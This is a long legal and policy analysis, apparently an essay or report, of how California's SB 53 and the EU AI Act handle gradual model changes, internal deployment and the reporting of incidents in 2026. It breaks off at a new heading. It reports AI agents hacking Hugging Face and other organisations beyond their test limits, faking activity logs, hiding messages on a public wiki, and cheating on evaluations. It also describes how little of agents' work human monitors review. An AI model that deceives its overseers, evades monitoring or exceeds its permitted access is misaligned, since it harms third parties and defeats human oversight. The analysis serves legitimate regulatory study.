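A decline of two points a month may never look like a substantial change. With 1,000 test cases, the margin of error is about two points, so chance could explain any one month's decline, though not the total. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change from the previous version that exceeds a chosen threshold. In its example, the threshold is ten points, and a medical model goes from recommending urgent help 90 percent of the time to 20 percent. Halden's updates would never exceed that threshold if Halden compared each version with the one before, but the sixth would exceed it if compared with the original, because the total decline would be 12 points.

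Under the FDA's guidance on changes to cleared devices, the manufacturer should compare each new version with the one the agency most recently cleared and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then. The AI Act has no explicit rule on cumulative changes, but Article 3(23) refers to the *initial* conformity assessment, which supports the same comparison. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could add a periodic review of whether a series of small updates has amounted to a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra compliance burden. Colorado's 2024 Act required an impact assessment every year, whether or not anything had changed.

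SB 53 does not specify which earlier version a developer should compare a changed model with. Large frontier developers must review their frameworks every year, but that review does not by itself require a new transparency report for a model that has changed gradually. Halden could adopt a criterion that compares each version only with the previous one, and if each change were small enough, no version would ever meet it. Anyone could see this criterion in the published framework, but SB 53 doesn't give the state the power to approve or reject it. The legislature could address gradual changes by requiring developers to compare each new version with the last one they reported on.

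## Does "deployment" include a company's use of its own model?

A frontier developer must publish the transparency report required by SB 53 only when it deploys a model, but it can use a model for months, or permanently, without releasing it. Researchers call this internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making an AI system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. California law does not count internal deployment as deployment, although some separate duties apply to it. In the EU, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers it.

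### Why internal use matters

AI companies have their newest models before their customers do. According to company documentation quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while still training the model, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". The paper also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

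Much of this use is AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies disclosed. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People read very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff review about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues worry that an agent with goals its developer did not intend could sabotage safety tests, or influence the training of the next model so that it has the same goals. This is a prediction, but the figures show that internal use is already large.

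Companies may never release some powerful models. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One thought companies would keep the full model and sell cheaper versions distilled from it.

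Internal versions can also be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper write that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change code or start training runs. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a problem because no customers or independent researchers are using the model. But the users are known employees, and internal use gives a company time to find faults. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and other work before it released GPT-4. If a law treated the first internal use like a public launch, companies would have less reason to delay a public release.

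### What "deploy" means in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company's own employees are not a third party in the ordinary sense. The definition also excludes access that a third party receives for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. This exclusion is sensible because a large developer's transparency report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and those evaluators need access before the developer can write the report.

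Suppose Halden, the invented company, gives fifty businesses a preview of its model to use for real work and comment on. If the businesses pay for it, their primary purpose is probably to use the model, which would mean Halden has deployed it. The Act also doesn't specify whether a sister company is a third party. It counts affiliates together when it measures revenue, which suggests that the legislature knew how to treat a corporate group as one company but did not do so here.

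Separate provisions cover internal use, but only for large frontier developers. Their published frameworks must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. The frameworks must also describe how the developers review their assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how they secure unreleased weights.

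A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal that accepts these summaries and incident reports.

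The public does not see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. A late amendment removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In a letter included in a Senate floor analysis, the bill's sponsors said the duty to manage internal-use risk came from the report by Governor Newsom's experts.

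### One model under SB 53, day by day

Suppose Halden earned $600 million last year and has never trained a frontier model before. It plans to pre-train one with 2 × 10^26 operations, using 100,000 H100 chips at half their rated speed. At that rate, the total passes 10^26 on day 24 and pre-training ends on day 47.

| Day | What happens | What SB 53 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pre-training starts | Halden becomes a large frontier developer. It must publish and follow a framework, give safety staff an anonymous channel for concerns, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
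| 24 | The total passes 10^26 operations | The model is now clearly a frontier model, so Halden must report any critical safety incident involving it |
| 60 | Twenty engineers start using an early version | Halden must manage the risk of internal use in the way its framework describes |
| 90 | Agents built on the model run experiments across the company | Halden must follow its review procedure before this step, if the use is "extensive" |
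| 120 | An outside laboratory tests the model | Nothing, because access for evaluation is not deployment |
| 150 | Three months have passed since internal use began | Halden sends the state a summary of any internal-use assessment, unless it has set another schedule |
| 200 | Halden starts selling access | Halden must publish the transparency report by this day |

The Act does not set a date for the first summary, so day 150 is only a reasonable reading. It is also unclear whether the duty to report incidents applies before day 24. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and Halden's model has not yet reached that threshold before then. But the Act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which makes sense only if the term includes an unfinished model. Including unfinished models seems the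 better reading, because otherwise Halden could not become a frontier developer on day 1.

Under this timetable, Halden does not have to publish anything about this model for the first 199 days. If it never released the model, it would never have to publish the transparency report. It also would not have to publish one if it kept the model for itself and sold only a distilled version trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because it would not have deployed the large model and the distilled version would not be a frontier model.

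If Halden's revenue had been $300 million, it would not have had to write a framework or send summaries either. Until it released the model, its main duties would have been to report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements and not retaliate against safety staff who raised concerns.

### How much do the internal-use duties require?

Kwon and Casper think the word "extensively" is the critical ambiguity in SB 53 and in New York's nearly identical provisions. Neither law specifies whether the word refers to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. But the word matters less than they suggest, because it appears only in the provision on reviewing safeguards before a decision. The duties to manage internal-use risk and send summaries apply to any amount of internal use. For Halden, the word mostly determines whether the review must happen before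 day 60 or before day 90.

There may be no clear moment for the review. Kwon and Casper note that a model can move gradually from experiments to everyday work. Use at Halden could grow from twenty engineers to the whole company without anyone deciding that it should. It would make more sense to require a review whenever the company gives the model a new kind of permission than to base the requirement on the number of users, since one agent with permission to start training runs may pose more risk than a thousand employees drafting emails. Halden could write this requirement into its framework, and SB 53 would then require the company to follow it.

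A bigger weakness of the summaries is that Halden has to summarise "any assessment" it makes, so what the state learns depends on how often and how thoroughly Halden assesses its own use. Kwon and Casper add that the state receives summaries rather than the underlying data and has no independent way to check them. California also has no register of frontier developers. New York's disclosure statements will identify the large developers that its law covers, but not the models they run internally.

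Employees may be the only other source of information. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without that responsibility who saw an agent misbehave would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. According to the Assembly committee, late amendments removed contractors from SB 53's protections.

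The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would give the government much more access but has a similar gap. It would require covered developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. It defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban on deploying without complying would not apply to a model that stayed inside the company. Officials would also have to know that the company was covered before they could ask for anything.

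### The EU's two triggers

The EU AI Act uses different terms. A "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, so the word has nothing to do with release. Most of a provider's duties depend instead on one of two events:

- **Placing on the market** means first making an AI system or GPAI model available on the Union market. The provider must supply it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", but need not charge for it.
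- **Putting into service** means supplying an AI system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose.

Under Article 2(1)(a), the EU AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the article mentions only placing on the market. The Act does not state whether it covers a company's internal use of its own model.

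Pistillo concludes that a company's use of its own model usually counts as deployment. The argument is fairly strong for AI systems, because the EU AI Act's definition of "putting into service" expressly includes the provider's own use. If Halden builds a coding agent and gives it to its staff in Paris, it has put a system into service. Halden is also a deployer in the Union, so Article 2(1)(b) covers it. Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act can also cover a system that runs abroad if someone uses its output in the Union, for example if the agent runs in California and the Paris staff use its research.

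This has little effect by itself. The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, which would not normally include running a research agent. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk fall on providers of GPAI models, so the important question for catastrophic risk is whether Halden has placed the *model* on the market.

Pistillo offers two ways to argue that a model used inside the company that made it has been placed on the market. The first is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The European Commission's Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and an EU regulation on deforestation uses a similar phrase to include goods for use in a trader's own business. Supplying a model to one's own staff might therefore count. Pistillo admits that this reading strains the natural meaning of the words and leaves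 little difference between the two triggers.

The other way, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, relies on Recital 97. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, permissions and computing resources to do useful work inside a company, and adding them turns it into a system. So when Halden's Paris staff start using the agent, Halden puts a system into service and, under the recital, places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper accept this reasoning too.

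The European Commission's GPAI guidelines seem to support part of this conclusion. Their examples of placing a model on the market include a model used for internal processes, but only if those processes "are essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or affect people's rights in the Union. Pistillo cites the example without these conditions, though a footnote quotes the matching sentence in Recital 97. Under that sentence, the duties for models "should in any case not apply" to purely internal processes that meet neither condition.

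The words "in any case" suggest that this exclusion applies even when the provider has built the model into a system. Pistillo must then also show that the internal use is essential to a product or affects rights. Agents that write most of the code for a chatbot Halden sells probably meet this condition. Agents that design a model Halden hopes to sell in two years might. Agents doing exploratory research not tied to any product probably don't, although they could escape Halden's control just as easily.

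### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as their "sole purpose". A company might argue that an agent doing AI research qualifies, but Pistillo thinks it usually would not, because "specifically" and "sole" require the company both to build the system for science and to use it for nothing else. Recital 25 confirms that other systems used for research remain subject to the Act, and treats "product-oriented" research separately.

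The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, while product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. Pistillo infers that both the scale and purpose of the work matter. A small model that researchers deliberately train to have a hidden goal, to study how to detect it, would therefore be exempt, but an agent that makes the company's training runs more efficient would not.

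The comparison is useful but not decisive, because REACH sets a limit of one tonne and the AI Act has no equivalent. Pistillo also acknowledges that the Large Hadron Collider is very large-scale scientific research, and that the GDPR describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A court that followed the GDPR might exempt considerably more.

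Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as covering only work *on* the model, such as training and testing, and not the work the model later does for the company, so it would not exempt every unreleased model. On this reading, the Act does not apply while Halden is developing the system but begins to apply when staff start using it, and Article 2(6) exempts the few systems made only for science.

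It is hard to tell when a company stops testing a model and starts using it. Anthropic described its early versions of Opus 4.6 as being for "provisional internal use and evaluation", which covers both. If twenty Halden engineers use a model for their normal work and report its mistakes, Halden can call this testing. That description becomes less convincing as more of the company depends on the model's output, but the Act does not specify when it stops being true.

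### Where Pistillo's argument is weakest

Under the Act, a company puts a system into service for its own use only if that use is "in the Union". If Halden's staff use the agent only in California, Halden has not put it into service, so Recital 97 does not apply. Article 2(1)(c) may still cover the system if its output reaches Europe, but that provision refers only to AI systems, not GPAI models. A company could therefore probably avoid the model duties by denying its European offices access to the agent. Pistillo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "in the Union", but even a broad interpretation would be unlikely to include an office in San Francisco.

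**Models versus systems.** For GPAI models, the operative text of the Act mentions only placing on the market, and the rule about building a model into a system appears only in Recital 97. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles. Pistillo relies on this principle to discount Recital 109, which seems to exempt scientific users of models more broadly than Article 2(6) does. A company could use it against Recital 97 too. Pistillo's best reply is that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means without contradicting it, and that otherwise the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weak models but not the most capable models. The reply is reasonable, but the oddity is smaller than it looks because the Act imposes few requirements on most internal systems.

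**Mixed purposes.** The word "sole" excludes a system that does scientific research in the morning and product work in the afternoon. A harder case is a general model that Halden trained for sale and then built into a separate agent used only for science. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo notes that the "or" might exempt the agent even though the model inside it had a commercial purpose. The purpose of research can also change later, as when an agent discovers a new training method while doing basic science and Halden then uses it in its next product. It would be strange if the original research lost its exemption retroactively, but if it does not, a company can describe a lot of useful work as science.

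### Duties before a release

Pistillo separates this from the question of what a provider must do before releasing a model that it does intend to sell. The Commission's position on that question is much clearer. The Commission counts pre-training as part of a model's lifecycle, so it expects the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk from pre-training onward. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes a statement to the same effect, in which the Commission adds that the duties cover potential loss of control and last until the model is retired.

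If Halden planned to sell its new model in the EU, it would therefore have duties there from day 1. Its estimate before pre-training, 2 × 10^26 operations, is twenty times the EU threshold, so Halden would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of making the estimate. The Commission could know about the model about six months before its release, whereas SB 53 does not require a company to tell California that a training run has started. A company that signs the Code of Practice also agrees to continue developing or using a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. For a model intended for the EU market, these duties would also cover the risks of internal use, whether or not Pistillo is right.

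The legal basis for this position is less secure than the Commission's statements suggest. According to Recital 97, the duties for models apply "once" the provider has placed the model on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes development before then. One way to reconcile these texts is to treat release as the event that makes the duties enforceable. On release day, Halden would have to be able to show that it had managed the risks since pre-training began. That gives Halden a good reason to manage them before release, but it does not clearly let the Commission intervene on day 90.

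The Commission's strongest powers have the same limitation. It can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, but these measures have little effect on a model that nobody outside the company can use. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act in the European Parliament, thinks the Commission has the powers it needs, but he referred to restricting or recalling models "placed on the EU market".

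Enforcement also depends on what the company plans to do. Suppose Halden intends to launch its model in Europe on day 200 but cancels the launch on day 150, and its staff in Paris keep using the model. Before the cancellation, the Commission could argue that Halden was preparing a model for the market. Afterwards, the Commission would have to rely on Pistillo's reading of internal use, which requires the use to be essential to a product or to affect people's rights. A company that had not decided whether to launch would be even harder to classify.

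The EU legislature could remove much of this doubt by amending Article 2(1)(a) and the definition of putting into service to include GPAI models. Limiting the change to models with systemic risk would keep it from covering too much. Otherwise, a bank that trained a modest language model for its own staff might have to prepare the documentation required of a provider. The Act would still not cover models used only outside the Union unless the amendment also changed the words "in the Union".

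## Did the definitions cover the AI testing incidents of 2026?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible and had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Anthropic soon disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares).

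Outside researchers also found two earlier incidents at OpenAI. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents used a largely dormant programming wiki as a message board for about two months. In May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a public software registry. Its operator suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

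### "Catastrophic risk" in California

California's SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" to set what a large developer must plan for and part of what it must report. In the text on Counsel Stack, the term requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

The Hugging Face hack fits two of the three kinds of conduct the definition covers. The agents carried out a cyberattack that no human directed, and they got out of OpenAI's control. But the damage was far less than $1 billion, and nobody was hurt.

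The damage must also come from a "single incident". Suppose agents made by Halden, the invented company, break into 200 businesses over a year and cause $10 million of damage at each. The total is $2 billion, but if each break-in is a separate incident, none of them meets the threshold. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

A threshold as high as 50 deaths is reasonable for deciding which risks a company must plan for, because the company has to act before anyone dies. It works less well for incident reports, because the state will probably already know if 50 people have died.

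### The four kinds of "critical safety incident"

SB 53's 15-day reporting duty covers four kinds of "critical safety incident".

| Kind of incident | What the Act requires | Did the Hugging Face hack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with weights | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because the damage was far too small |
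| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Only deception could have made the hack reportable. Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in July and found all of them uncertain.

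**Deception of the developer.** In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, published their findings. According to Pho's article in Mission Local, METR reported that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear way to deceive whoever monitors it, so this condition now looks much easier to meet.

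SB 53's reporting duty has an exception only for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. Mission Local describes the exception more broadly, as covering incidents in any evaluation. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment, so the exception probably doesn't apply, although OpenAI could argue that "this behavior" includes hacking in general.

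**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest condition to meet, partly because the Act does not specify what to compare the risk with. OpenAI could argue that its models were just as dangerous the day before the hack, so the hack revealed a risk without increasing it. The state could reply that, under the Act, the test is what the behaviour "demonstrates", and that about 700 agents joining an attack on a company demonstrates more danger than anyone had assumed. Arnold and Llerena lean towards OpenAI's side. They point out that most improvements in capability increase the risk somewhat, and that a hack with limited financial harm is far less serious than mass casualties.

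The state decided that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". His reading is defensible because of the last condition, but he gave it before METR published its evidence about the logs. No court has considered the question.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the definition is circular. SB 53 requires a company to report only if a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but a government needs information from the company to work out whether either is true, and the report is meant to provide that information.

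According to the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a report covers only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. Reports are exempt from the public records law, and the public will see only an anonymised annual summary. The public therefore learned more from OpenAI's voluntary announcement than it would have from a compulsory report.

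The laws in New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically, so they have the same gap. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026, fifteen days before OpenAI's disclosure.

### Calls to change California's law

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the hack because it had "multiple state pathways" for doing so. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, argued more specifically that SB 1047 would have led to compulsory audits and required companies to take additional measures against a loss of control. That seems to describe the bill accurately, but nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed the weakness in OpenAI's test environment.

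OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. These incidents would be limited to "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

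The definition of a critical safety incident already covers frontier models that the developer has not deployed, so extending the law to training and evaluation would change less than it seems. Counting an intrusion that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion would be the more important change. The word "could" would also make the law cover some near misses.

OpenAI's wording would clearly cover the Hugging Face hack, but it might not cover the company's other incidents. Anyone could edit the German wiki, so the agents did not have to bypass security controls to post there. The RubyGems incident is harder to classify because the facts are disputed. Independent researchers say the agents looked for a way to exploit a security flaw, while OpenAI says they carried out harmless tasks and gathered public information.

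Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, warned in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the proposal could protect OpenAI from competition. He argued that the staff and technology needed for monitoring would cost smaller developers relatively more. OpenAI used a similar argument against state regulation in 2025. The legislature could address much of this concern by applying the new duties only to large frontier developers.

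Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, as well as events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as biology, or reveal a failure of safety measures. An agency would refine the list by regulation. To limit the burden, companies could report most events periodically and in aggregate, and send only a brief notice during an emergency. The proposal would have covered all of OpenAI's known incidents, but "unexpected" is vague, and companies would need the regulations to know which unexpected events to report.

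None of these proposals seems to have changed the definition yet. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents as something California needs to ensure, and Governor Newsom's proposals that month were recommendations.

California has other ways to respond, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the hack. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking this requirement with GPT-5.3-Codex. Members of both parties in Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026).

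### "Serious incident" in the EU

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, about any "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

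- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

| | California's "critical safety incident" | The EU's "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | One person, if the cause is loss of control or tampering with weights; otherwise more than 50 | One person |
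| Property damage | More than $1 billion | "Serious" |
| Fundamental rights | No separate category | Included |
| Deception that harms nobody | Included if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No separate category |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |

The EU's term covers much more than California's, but California's can include incidents in which no one is harmed. Suppose Halden discovers that its model has been faking its activity logs to gain control of the company's computers, and engineers stop it before it does any harm. If this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, Halden must tell California. It may have nothing to report in the EU, because the model has not harmed anyone.

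The EU's definition is also less certain. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms undefined or vague. A company may not know when harm to property becomes "serious", though it can usually tell whether someone has died.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The hack might count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations if the agents reached personal data. OpenAI's report does not settle whether the hack met the definition of a serious incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company may report an event that falls outside the definition.

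OpenAI did not file a formal report about RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but acknowledges that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Even if RubyGems is critical infrastructure, a four-day suspension of new accounts is hardly an "irreversible" disruption. The better argument for a duty to report is that hundreds of malicious files and the work of removing them amounted to serious harm to property, though reasonable lawyers could disagree about that.

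Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report, but would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The spokesperson's confirmation is probably the better evidence, though it does not show that OpenAI reported promptly.

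It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki. The Code of Practice that OpenAI signed gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. OpenAI argued that the industry has no "clear standard for how to report misalignment" (quoted in Euronews, 2026), and it published a voluntary reporting framework in mid-September. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that legislators should expand the existing laws.

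### Can the Commission investigate a test?

The Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to AI providers by 21 September. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain and test their models. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies that could open that month or in January. But the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

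The Commission bases its case for jurisdiction on its view that a provider must manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This theory helps the Commission because it does not depend on whether the hack was a "serious incident". The Commission would need to show that OpenAI should have recognised the risk that its agents might escape and attack someone, and that it did too little about that risk.

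Lawyers who doubt this rely mainly on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Soares quotes the researcher Gianmarco Gori, who describes the Act as "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market. OpenAI has said the model primarily responsible for the Hugging Face hack was an internal research model it never released. On the lawyers' reading, that model was never a product, so the duties in Article 55 never applied to it.

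The objection is stronger for the research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's agents also used. Arnold and Llerena describe only the research model as unreleased, and if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, an exemption for testing before release would not cover it. If OpenAI built the research model by further training one it had already released, the Commission might still be able to regulate it, since its guidelines count a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. If OpenAI trained the research model from scratch and never meant to sell it, the lawyers probably have the better case.

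The Commission could also start from the Code of Practice. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the commitments they made by signing it, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Pandit also thinks regulators should clarify which safeguards they can demand, such as limits on a model's internet access. That would be more useful than banning the sale of a model, because the company can reply that it has switched to a different one.

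### Deliberate choices and accidents of wording

California's legislature chose most of the limits that kept the Hugging Face hack outside SB 53. An earlier version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, had considerably broader definitions.

| | July 2025 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with weights | Reportable even if it harmed nobody | Must cause death or bodily injury |
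| Loss of control | Damage to money or property was enough | Must cause death or bodily injury |
| Deception | No need to show increased risk | Must show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophe | More than 100 people or $1 billion, from an incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50 people or $1 billion, from a single incident |

The draft would probably have required OpenAI to report the hack, either as a loss of control that damaged Hugging Face's property or as deception. Legislators narrowed the draft's definition by requiring actual harm, which the committee's September analysis lists among the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

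There was a reasonable argument for including a test of increased risk. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Without the test of increased risk, a developer might have had to report every time a model tampered with its monitoring to get a better score, and Cal OES would have had to find the important reports among them. That argument does not apply to stolen weights, because thefts of a frontier model should be rare and the state would want to know about one before the thief used the model to injure someone.

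Other problems look more like accidents. The legislature probably did not mean to leave it unclear whether "this behavior" refers to deception or hacking, and it added "materially increased" without saying what the increase is measured against. New York and Illinois then copied both phrases.

The EU deliberately exempted research, but the drafters may not have considered a test that harms a company with no part in it. The definition of "serious incident" also fits Article 55 poorly, because it refers to a malfunction of an AI *system*, while Article 55 requires providers of *models* to report. The mismatch hardly matters for the Hugging Face hack, because an agent is a system. It would matter if someone stole the weights of an unreleased model, since no system would have malfunctioned and nobody would yet have been harmed. The provider might then have to rely on the Code's five-day deadline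 for cybersecurity breaches to know that it should report the theft to the AI Office, and SB 53 would not require it to report the theft to California.

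## Who settles the meaning of an unclear term?

SB 53 leaves open whether the compute used to generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning counts towards its training compute. For Halden, the invented company, this can determine whether its model is a frontier model. Halden can pick the reading it prefers, but a regulator and a court may each read the law differently, and the three readings differ in legal force.

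| Interpreter | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The GPAI guidelines | Do not bind the courts, but show how the Commission will enforce the Act |
| California agency | The view of Cal OES that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable | A court may give it some weight |
| US federal agency | A regulation defining "frontier model" | Binding if Congress gave the agency power to define the term; otherwise it depends on how persuasive it is |
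| Large frontier developer | Its published safety framework | SB 53 requires the company to follow it |
| Court | A judgment on what a term means | Binds the parties, and usually lower courts too if it comes from an appeal court |

### The Commission and the EU courts

A provider's duties come from the AI Act, so ignoring the GPAI guidelines doesn't in itself break the law. But the Commission investigates and fines providers of general-purpose models, so a provider that disagrees with the guidelines should expect to defend its own reading of the Act.

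The guidelines also restrict the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. The guidelines set the threshold for becoming a provider at a third of the original model's compute, so a company that fine-tunes a model with a tenth could cite this ruling if the Commission fined it as a provider.

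Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it may reject the guidelines. It could decide, for example, that a small fine-tune that removes a model's safeguards makes the modifier a provider. Companies that had relied on the one-third rule would have a good argument against fines for past conduct, but would have to comply from then on.

A definition can reach the EU courts in two ways. A company can challenge a Commission decision, first in the General Court and then, on points of law, in the Court of Justice. Or a national court can refer a question it must resolve to decide a case. The second route is less likely for general-purpose models, because the Commission rather than national authorities enforces the rules on them. A private dispute could still lead to a referral, for instance if Halden and a customer disagreed about which of them was the provider.

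By early December 2026 the Commission had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither company yet had a fine or ban to contest. The pending Hungarian case on Google's Gemini concerns copyright law and will not decide what the AI Act means by a "model" or a "provider".

### Who can interpret SB 53?

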